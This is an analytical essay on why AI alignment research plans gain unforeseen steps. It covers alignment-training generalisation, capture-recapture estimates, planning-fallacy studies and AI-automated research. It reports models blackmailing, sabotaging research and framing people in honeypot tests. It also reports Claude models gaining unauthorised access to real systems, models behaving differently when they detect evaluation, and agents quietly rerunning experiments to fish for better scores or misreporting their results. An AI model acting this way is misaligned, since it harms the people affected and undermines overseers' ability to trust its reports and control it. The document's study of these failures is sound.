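### Training on cases like the test

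The second added step was to show that alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first asked why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. When the models began to work as agents, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

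The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so their pretraining data couldn't have included the published descriptions. For Sonnet 4, the team averaged the rate of misaligned behaviour over three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for crimes.

| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
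|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model resists the honeypot | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The fourth and fifth rows have the same test score, but their results differed on a separate, broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test didn't reduce misalignment on that audit. The advice data produced the best overall result, even though in those conversations the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The quality of the answers greatly affected the test score, which was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

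Kutasov and colleagues revealed a second reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's good scores. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on cases like these tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

In another set of experiments, training on both documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the material wasn't about blackmail and didn't resemble the tests. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't know exactly why the stories help, and haven't tested systematically whether the methods work equally well on larger models.

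Other groups have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length, and on more realistic tests the choice of documents hardly mattered. The two companies used different documents and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that filtering bad examples out of training data works surprisingly poorly. For some sets of prompts, dropping the prompts didn't remove a model's tendency to blackmail, but having a different model write the answers did. This fits Anthropic's finding that merely selecting well-behaved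 transcripts achieved little.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has methods that generalise better than training on the test, but it evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved.

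### Steps that reopen

Unlike a proved theorem, a claim that a model is safe in some respect may no longer hold when the model or the way it is used changes. For example, chat-based safety training was no longer complete once people gave the models tools.

Anthropic's overall assessment of risk has also changed. On July 30, 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cybersecurity safeguards for evaluation, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems that the company had described in earlier system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very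 low" to "low". The company had become less certain how much the two known problems mattered.

Researchers may soon have to revisit another check, which is reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. This check depends on the model writing its thoughts down, and Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. Petri 2.0's measure of stated recognition has the same weakness.

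A roadmap for this kind of work therefore needs two things that a roadmap for a theorem doesn't. The first is a completion test that is independent of the training target. The team should choose the test before training begins and should not use it to produce training data or to choose between methods. If it is used to choose between methods, the chosen method's score on it will tend to be too high.

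The completion test also needs varied scenarios. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behaviour on such cases is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But 300 variants of three scenarios, as in the suite Anthropic set aside for Haiku 4.5, are far from independent.

The second is a date for retesting. A sensible entry would be "retest on the next model, when the training mix or main use changes, or by June 1, whichever comes first". The retest should measure evaluation awareness again, because the earlier measurement was made on a different model.

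### Whether this is just routine engineering

Some people would say that none of these steps should count as unforeseen, because every product needs new tests when it changes and AI companies are fixing the problems about as fast as they appear. Anthropic corrected the blackmail problem between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues describe their way of working as a standard process. When Petri 2.0 came out, newer models from several companies did better than their predecessors on most measures. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

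The best evidence for this view is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten known failures, such as deception or flattery, in small open models. The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the targeted behaviour in nearly all the Petri audits, which had not been used to select them.

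Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents, which cost about $4 an hour each, overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, although the researchers had no chance to refine their ideas. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

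This is strong evidence that known, measurable failures have become easy to reduce. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, as in *Teaching Claude Why*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

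Evaluation awareness is the hardest case for the optimistic view because it affects the measurements that the other fixes depend on. Its measured share in Anthropic's audits rose in late 2026 despite a year of work on making them more realistic, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Human review is an imperfect backup. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models whose write-ups convince reviewers that they have accomplished things they haven't. A manager can reasonably treat a new failure as routine engineering if it has several good benchmarks, but checking whether those benchmarks still measure real behaviour is not routine.

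### Planned, added and reopened steps, 2025 to 2026

| Date | Step | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Test for bad behaviour, train against it, test again | The original plan, in continuous use |
| 2025 | Extend safety training from chats to agents with tools | Reopened after Claude 4; much improved since Opus 4.5 |
| October 2025 | Correct test scores for evaluation awareness | Added; partly measured, open |
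| May 2026 | Show that alignment training carries over to unfamiliar situations | Added; better methods exist, open |
| September 2026 | Keep the assessed risk from misalignment "very low" | Reopened; now "low" |
| November 2026 | Measure how evaluation awareness changes the newest model's behaviour | Reopened by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| December 2026 | Detect bad intentions that a model doesn't write down | Possible addition |

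The routine gained two clearly new steps in little more than a year, and three existing steps reopened. The reopened steps belong in a separate count because they add work but not a new kind of problem.

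## Estimating how many steps are still missing

A plan's missing steps are easy to count ten years later, but a manager needs the number at the start. The best way to estimate it depends on why the steps are missing.

Some missing steps are visible to anyone who reads the plan carefully enough. For instance, years before experiments showed that the problem had to be solved, Irving and others warned that debaters could hide flaws in long arguments. For steps like these, a manager can ask independent reviewers to list what the plan lacks, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many steps they all missed. Other steps appear only after someone has solved an earlier one. Nobody could have listed feature absorption as a problem before sparse autoencoders existed. A manager can estimate the number of such steps only from how many new ones earlier solutions have revealed.

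Most plans are missing both kinds of steps, so it makes sense to review the plan first and then add an allowance for steps discovered during the work.

### Two reviewers and one plan

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then catch a second sample. If half the animals in the second sample have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. In software inspection, people read a document to look for defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's use in this field to 1992.

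The same calculation works for missing steps. Suppose two reviewers read a plan separately. One lists 12 missing steps, the other lists 10, and 6 steps are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of what is missing. If so, the 10 steps on the second list are half the total:

total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The reviewers found 16 different steps between them, so about 4 are still unseen.

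The estimate of 4 unseen steps depends heavily on which steps count as the same. If the person comparing the lists accepts only 5 matches, the estimated total is 24 steps, with 7 unseen. With 7 matches, it is 17 steps, with 2 unseen. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for software bugs, treats two bug reports as the same if fixing the cause of either would also fix the other. A similar test would work for research steps, and someone other than the reviewers should apply it.

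The formula breaks down if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A version by Chapman avoids this:

total ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of matches. The example gives 19.4. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 kinds of inspection and found that Chapman's version was the best of six methods for deciding whether a document needed another inspection. But no formula is reliable with very short lists. If two reviewers each find 2 of 30 missing steps, with none in common, Chapman's formula estimates a total of 8 instead of 30.

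### Results from software inspection

The most thorough test of these methods used eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects, that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) formed every possible team of two or more inspectors for each document and compared the teams' estimates with the true number of defects.

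The estimates were mostly too low. For pairs of inspectors, the simple formula had a median error of −45%. If the estimate in the example were off by that much, the plan would lack about 36 steps, and 20 would be unseen rather than 4.

Briand and colleagues tried to correct for this by scaling up each document's estimate according to the typical error on the other documents. For pairs of inspectors, the correction roughly tripled the variance of the estimates. Estimates that had been severely low were still too low, and those that had been only slightly low became too high.

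Adding reviewers worked better. With fewer than four inspectors, no method kept the typical error below 20% without sometimes producing wild overestimates. For four or more, Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, which in its simplest form is

total ≈ D + f × (t − 1) / t

where D is the number of different steps found, f is the number that only one reviewer found, and t is the number of reviewers. If four reviewers find 18 different steps, 6 of which are on only one list, the estimate is 18 + 6 × 3/4, or 22.5. When reviewers have found nearly everything, few steps are on only one list. The choice of formula isn't settled, though. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), which used data from 73 inspectors, favoured a different group of estimators.

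An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. In simulations by El-Emam and Laitenberger, using Chapman's formula to decide when to inspect again did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. They also cite a literature review which found that inspections catch 57% of defects on average. If the two reviewers in the example together caught the same share, the 16 steps they found would be part of a total of about 28.

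Managers can also ask reviewers what share of the missing steps they think they found. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which software inspectors' guesses had a median error of zero. Those inspectors may have learned from seeing which defects turned up later, and few reviewers of research plans get that feedback.

### Shared blind spots

Capture-recapture gives low estimates partly because some steps are harder to find than others. Suppose a plan lacks 20 steps, of which 10 are obvious and 10 are obscure. Each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding each obvious step and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each reviewer lists 10 steps and 8.2 are on both lists, so the estimate is 100 / 8.2, or about 12. Together the reviewers have found almost 12 steps, so the review looks complete even though about 8 steps are still missing.

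Researchers who have read the same papers are likely to miss the same steps. AI reviewers are cheap enough to run by the dozen, but they may be even more likely to miss the same steps as each other. Paina and colleagues had AI agents search 20 code repositories for bugs, then compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. On average, 57% of the bugs reported in one run of GPT-5.6 Luna also appeared in another run. Capture-recapture would imply that each run finds 57% of all the bugs, but a run found only 7.6% of the bugs the maintainers fixed.

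Using several different models helps less than one might expect. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs of Luna had found, but only 5% of the bugs that all nine had missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for people is 0.1 to 0.3.

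Combining people and AI systems should produce a longer list, but it can make the estimate far too high. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, describes a paper in which human and AI reviewers found almost entirely different flaws. If two reviewers list 12 and 10 steps and share only one because they look for different things, the formula gives a total of 120. A manager should therefore use a varied group to find missing steps, but treat an estimate based on similar reviewers as a minimum.

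Another option is to test the reviewers by deleting some steps from the plan before they read it. If they put back 4 out of 5, they seem to find about 80% of what is missing. Software engineers have tried this since the 1970s by planting defects in programs. Briand and colleagues note critics' objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Deleted steps are probably easier to find too, because somebody has already thought of them.

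### Steps revealed by solving other steps

No review can list a problem that depends on a result nobody has yet. The new-step ratio, r, is the average number of new required steps revealed by each step that is solved. If a plan has k steps, solving them reveals about kr more. Solving those reveals kr², and so on:

expected total = k + kr + kr² + … = k / (1 − r)

A plan with 5 steps should therefore take 10 in all if r is 0.5, and 25 if r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, but the programme could still finish if several solutions in a row happen to reveal no new steps. At r = 1.2, a five-step plan has about a 15% chance of ever finishing.

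That chance assumes that the number of new steps from each solution follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. On the same assumption, the standard deviation of the total is

√(k × r / (1 − r)³)

For k = 5, this is about 4.5 steps when r is 0.5 and 22 when r is 0.8. The totals are also skewed. At r = 0.8, half of five-step plans finish within 18 steps, but roughly one in ten takes more than 50.

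If the plan has been reviewed, k should include both the missing steps the review found and its estimate of those still unseen. The formula treats r as constant for simplicity, but the first solutions in a new area might reveal more problems than later ones. The formula would then overestimate the total for a plan that is well under way.

### Ratios from the agendas

The table applies this to the agendas' records. It treats a step as solved if later work could build on the result, even if the solution was partial or purely theoretical. The third column counts only the clearer additions, and the fourth counts those among them that followed from a solved step. The last column is the fourth divided by the second.

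| Agenda | Steps solved | New steps | New steps revealed by a solution | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, 2020–2025 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021–2026 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Undefined |
| Debate, 2018–2025 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent foundations, 2014–2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment tests and training, 2025–2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, February–October 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
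| All six | 8 | 14 | 5 | 0.63 |

In interpretability, researchers who extracted features from language models found absorption and the error that larger SAEs don't remove. In debate, better rules against evasion exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the theoretical solution to that problem requires stable arguments. Anthropic trained away blackmail in its tests, then found that training on cases like the tests hadn't carried over to other situations. The remaining nine additions came from experiments, further theory or changes in the models. A good review might have found some of these nine in advance, so a manager who has already held a review should use the fourth column to avoid counting those steps twice.

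With r at 0.63, a five-step plan would take about 13 steps. But that estimate of r comes from only eight solved steps, which produced five new ones. If the number of new steps follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.20 to 1.46. A five-step plan would take about 6 steps at the lower end of that interval, while the expected total at the upper end is infinite.

The result also depends on which programmes are included. Without Anthropic's Roadmap, whose goals are mostly short-term, solving five steps led to five new ones, so r is 1 and even the central estimate of the total is infinite. If r stayed at 0.63, its 95% interval would exclude 1 only after about 30 solved steps.

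A manager can't predict from these figures whether a new agenda will finish. The ratio is more useful when a team tracks it within its own programme and logs when it solved each step and what the solution revealed. Even then, the team will need to solve many steps before it can learn much from its record.

### Biases in the counts

The table over-represents well-known programmes with troubled histories, because people write about a research programme when something surprising happens to it. Suppose a large number of agendas have each solved two steps and the true ratio is 0.5, so the average agenda has gained one new step. By chance, about 8% will have gained three or more. Someone who studied only those would measure a ratio of about 1.6.

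The size of a step is a matter of judgement. Splitting only the new steps in two doubles r, while splitting every step leaves it unchanged. It is easy to split only the new ones by mistake, because people describe the problems they are struggling with in detail and sum up the solved ones in a line. For example, absorption and the unexplained error could reasonably count as a single step, "make SAEs capture what the model represents". This would lower the overall ratio to 0.5 and the total for a five-step plan from about 13 to 10.

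The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had the same difficulty when it judged its ELK prize. Some proposals failed on a counterexample that was technically different from one in ARC's original report but had an "identical structure". ARC found it ambiguous whether those proposals had overcome the earlier counterexample. A team can reduce such problems by writing down its rule for counting steps before it starts and applying that rule the same way to old and new steps.

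People find more problems when they search harder. GPT-5.6 Luna reported 2,027 bugs at the lowest reasoning effort that Paina and colleagues tested and 6,636 at the highest. The share that matched the maintainers' fixes stayed at about 7%. Most of the other reports were valid too, but Paina and colleagues estimate that the maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least a decade. Reviewers of a research plan can likewise list many genuine problems that the plan doesn't have to solve.

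Adversarial search, such as ARC's builder-breaker method, makes this worse. ARC partly allowed for this when judging its prize by considering how pessimistic each counterexample was. A proposal that an obvious trick could defeat got at most an honourable mention, while one that failed only under a substantial extra assumption could win a prize. The simplest safeguard for a roadmap is to count a counterexample as a missing step only once the team has changed its plan because of it.

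Other biases make the counts too low. If a step was solved only last year, researchers have had little time to find any new steps it revealed. Researchers whose programmes fail may also never publish their plans, as with MIRI's non-public research. Nobody knows whether these biases outweigh the ones that make the counts too high.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long list of missing steps can also make a plan look more hopeless than it is. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a probability of 50%, which multiplies out to about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

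One mistake in such estimates is to judge each stage as if nothing had happened at the earlier ones. A candidate who has already won several contests is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Similarly, a research team's success on 15 of its 20 steps is a reason to raise the estimates for the last five. Another problem is that people rarely assign very high probabilities. Even at 90% per step, a 20-step plan has only a 12% chance of success, and a sceptic can lower this estimate further by splitting the plan into more steps.

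For research plans, the most important mistake is to ignore alternative routes. The formula k / (1 − r) counts the steps on one route, but a team that meets a hard problem may be able to avoid it by taking another. For example, a team that traces behaviours with neurons instead of SAEs avoids both absorption and the SAE's error, but has to work out how to group neurons. This replaces two new steps with one, which lowers the overall ratio in the table from 0.63 to 0.5.

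Yudkowsky's most extreme example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death can later be revived. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that the estimate left out alternative routes on purpose because one route seemed far more likely than any other. Kaufman also wanted to see more examples before calling the method a fallacy.

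Kaufman has a point, since multiplying the probabilities is correct if every stage is required and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. Another commenter doubted that anyone could do this properly for about 30 stages. For a roadmap, it is more practical to ask what the team would do if a given step turned out to be impossible. If the team has a good answer, the step is required only for the current route, and the team should note that in the roadmap.

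Counting routes can mislead in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If a goal has five possible routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%, provided they succeed or fail independently. Research routes often aren't independent. If all five depend on a test that the model can't recognise as a test, and nobody can build one, all five will fail.

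## Turning missing steps into a time budget

Turning an estimate of how many steps a plan lacks into a schedule also requires estimating how long each step will take. People often get this wrong even for familiar work. The planning fallacy is the tendency to be confident that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. A research plan can therefore allow too little time both because steps are missing and because the known ones take longer than expected.

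### Missed dates, even in the worst case

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Four had not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, or 64% longer. Only 30% of the whole group met their own date.

The students also predicted when they would finish if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished even by that date. Still, students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so multiplying every guess by about 1.6 would have removed most of the average error.

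In a second study, students predicted when they would finish tasks they planned to do within a week. For academic work, they were 74% sure, on average, of meeting their dates, but met only 37% of them. Students with an external deadline were much more likely to meet it (81%) than their own prediction (39%). A deadline can get a student to finish an essay, but it helps less with a research problem that nobody knows how to solve.

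Buehler and colleagues asked 78 more students to think aloud as they made their predictions. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about possible obstacles. The students could remember being late before, but they blamed temporary and specific causes more often for their own lateness than for a friend's. A research team might similarly blame its last delay on a broken computing cluster and see no reason to allow for another delay.

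A fourth study tested a remedy on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to do a one-hour computer assignment. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, which made little difference. A third group also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

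| Group | Average underestimate | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1.3 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 1.0 day | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Applied past assignments to this one | 0.1 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

The third group's predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, but individual predictions missed by as much as before, because more of them were now too long. This is good enough for a funder with 50 projects, because the errors will partly cancel out. A manager with one project gets an estimate that could still be much too short or much too long.

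Asking outsiders doesn't solve the problem either. In a final study, observers predicted when other students would finish. They used past experience more than the students had, and their predictions were too long.

### Listing the parts

Another remedy is to list a task's parts before estimating the whole. Kruger and Evans tested this in 2004 with tasks such as getting ready for a date. According to Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, people who broke a task into steps gave longer estimates and showed less of the planning fallacy.

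In 2008, Forsyth and Burt had people allot time to each part of a task separately. In all three experiments, these times added up to significantly more than people allotted to the same task as a whole. One possible explanation was that people round up the time for each small part. In the third experiment, participants marked a time line instead of giving numbers, and the results suggested that rounding probably wasn't the cause.

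The evidence is mixed. *Backward planning*, a later paper co-written by Buehler, cites both of these studies in favour of listing parts and two 1997 studies, by Byram and by Connolly and Dean, against it. The benefit seems weaker when a task has few parts, the parts are easy, or the task is far in the future. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to two surveys, one of which had them break down a to-do list. The workers given that survey did break down the list, but this didn't reduce the planning fallacy.

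A research plan has many difficult parts, which should make listing them more useful, but its later steps may be years away. The kind of uncertainty may also matter. Carney (2023) reports in a poster that listing parts lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance, such as whether a train will be late. Much of the uncertainty in research comes from not knowing how something works. If Carney's result holds up, listing may lengthen estimates least for the steps that most need it.

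Listing a project's steps can correct an estimate that left out known work, such as cleaning data or waiting for computing time. Suppose a team guesses that a project will take 24 months, then lists five steps and estimates six months for each. The new total of 30 months is probably better, but it includes no time for a sixth step that nobody has thought of.

### Three ways to set a reserve

The simplest time reserve is a flat percentage. It needs no data, anyone can check it, and a team can't easily argue it down by explaining why this project is special. Its weakness is that the percentage is the same for a routine engineering goal and a new line of research.

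A flat percentage also contains a hidden assumption about the new-step ratio, r. If all steps take the same time, the reserve that covers the average number of new steps is

reserve = r / (1 − r)

as a fraction of the original plan. It comes to 25% at r = 0.2, 100% at r = 0.5 and 400% at r = 0.8. Someone who adds 60%, which would have been roughly right for the student theses, is assuming that r is no more than about 0.38 and that the known steps won't overrun at all.

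The second method is reference class forecasting, which bases the reserve on how comparable projects turned out. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the procedure that Kahneman and Lovallo proposed in 2003. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and compares the new project with that distribution. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, applied a simpler version by comparing predicted with actual costs in a large sample.

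The same approach works for time. If 80% of comparable projects took no more than 1.8 times as long as planned, a 30-month plan needs 54 months for an 80% chance of finishing. The forecaster doesn't need to know what will go wrong, because the old projects' overruns already include the time spent on unforeseen steps. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay that recommends this method, warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" and advises accepting it anyway.

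But the essay recommends reference class forecasting only for a project broadly similar to earlier ones. *Backward planning* notes the support for the method in large construction projects, but describes cases with such a clear comparison class as "relatively rare". A railway builder can look up hundreds of earlier projects, whereas alignment researchers have a handful of agendas, most of which never published a target date. Superalignment ended too early to test its deadline, and the dated goals on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are mostly short projects.

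A small comparison class gives only rough answers, even if it is well chosen. Suppose a forecaster has four past projects and sets the reserve equal to the worst overrun among them. If the new project is comparable, its overrun is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it has a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding the reserve. Four past projects can therefore support a budget with an 80% chance of being enough, but a 95% chance would take 19.

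The third method uses the new-step ratio, r. It doesn't require target dates, only a record of which steps a programme solved and what those solutions revealed, and a team can update it during the work. However, the agendas' combined record only narrows r to between about 0.20 and 1.46, and the reserve is extremely sensitive to r within that range.

An alignment agenda should use these methods for different parts of the estimate. The team's own past overruns are the best guide to how long known steps take, and r gives a range for how many steps will follow. Teams with neither kind of record can use a flat percentage as a minimum. A manager who has complete overrun figures for comparable agendas shouldn't also add a reserve for new steps, because the overruns already include the time those steps took.

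### A 30-month plan with a 48-month deadline

A plan with five steps of six months each should take 30 months. If the deadline is in 48 months, the reserve is 18 months, or 60% of the planned time, which is enough for three unforeseen steps of the same length.

If the number of new steps from each solution follows a Poisson distribution, a plan that starts with k steps takes exactly n steps in all with probability

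P(n) = (k / n) · e^(−rn) · (rn)^(n−k) / (n − k)!

With k = 5 and r = 0.5, the probabilities of needing five, six, seven and eight steps are 8.2%, 12.4%, 13.2% and 12.2%, which gives a 46% chance of meeting the deadline. The chance of finishing in 30 months, as planned, is only 8.2%.

The last column below shows what happens if AI assistance halves the time per step, so that sixteen steps fit into 48 months.

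| r | Average total steps | Chance if 8 steps fit | Chance if 16 steps fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 93% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 46% | 92% |
| 5/8 (the six agendas combined) | 13.3 | 29% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 14% | 46% |
| 1 | Infinite | 5% | 19% |

If r is 1.46, the top of its interval, the chance of fitting into eight steps is below 1%. The agendas' record is therefore consistent with this plan being either almost certain to meet its deadline or almost certain to miss it. A single percentage would hide this uncertainty, so a plan should show the chance for at least two values of r.

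Budgeting for the average number of steps isn't very safe either. At r = 0.5, the average is 10 steps, or 60 months, and the chance of finishing by then is 65%. For an 80% chance of finishing, the budget has to cover 13 steps, or 78 months.

These figures assume that the steps run in sequence, have equal length and are all solvable. They also assume that r stays the same throughout. Each assumption can change the result considerably:

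- **Sequence.** If a large enough team could start on every step as soon as it appeared, the chance at r = 0.8 would rise from 14% to 73%, which is a bigger gain than halving the length of the steps. But many steps can't start until another is finished.
- **Equal length.** One step as long as the 43 months between the naming of superposition and the first convincing SAE features would use up 90% of the time before the deadline. If the known steps overran as much as the student theses did, each would take nearly ten months, and the original five would miss the deadline without any new ones.
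- **Solvability.** If each step had a 5% chance of being impossible, and the team had no way around it, the 46% at r = 0.5 would fall to 33%.

### Faster work on measurable problems

The best evidence that AI can shorten steps in alignment research comes from the automated researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one over several runs. Ideas from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average, although the best idea came much closer to the agents' best method.

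Part of the agents' advantage came from the number of attempts. They tried around 150 methods for each kind of failure, and the best of that many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. But a manager who needs a good method cares more about having one within two days than about whether the comparison was fair.

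The agents could try so many methods because each took only about 30 minutes to train on one GPU. With five agents working in parallel, 150 half-hour runs take 15 hours of training. If each run took a week, the same search would take 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect run length to matter because harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

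Mathematics has sped up even more. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a new internal model that the company began training on August 28, 2026, had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems by September 21. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of a much larger set of results.

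The set contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of them took computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, or about 11 for each group of results. A research step that can be stated as a precise conjecture might therefore take hours instead of years, but a plan shouldn't count on the model solving any particular one.

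Some steps in alignment theory, such as ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and the theoretical repairs to debate, have this form. But researchers first had to decide what to prove, and ARC hasn't finished deciding that for its matching sampling principle. So an AI system that proves theorems in an afternoon will shorten only part of such a step.

### Slower progress on open-ended research

Results are much weaker when the AI has to come up with the idea, carry it out and judge whether it worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique. The test compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

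On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. The method also seemed to be copied from earlier ones. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. People therefore had to check every result, which uses up some of the time that AI assistance saves. Chen and colleagues' agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor caught attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, and 26 of those 39 were reruns of this kind.

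Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it evidently remembered from its training data. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments gave negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. They tested only one innovation and stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so a 2027 plan shouldn't treat the 15% as a lasting limit.

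A Princeton team found something similar with a different test. It gave an agent system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each, and the papers' authors graded the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language repost of a Nature Portfolio article, reports grades of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments and handled the engineering well, but left much of its time and computing power unused. Some experts blamed the software around the model and thought tighter constraints would fix part of the problem.

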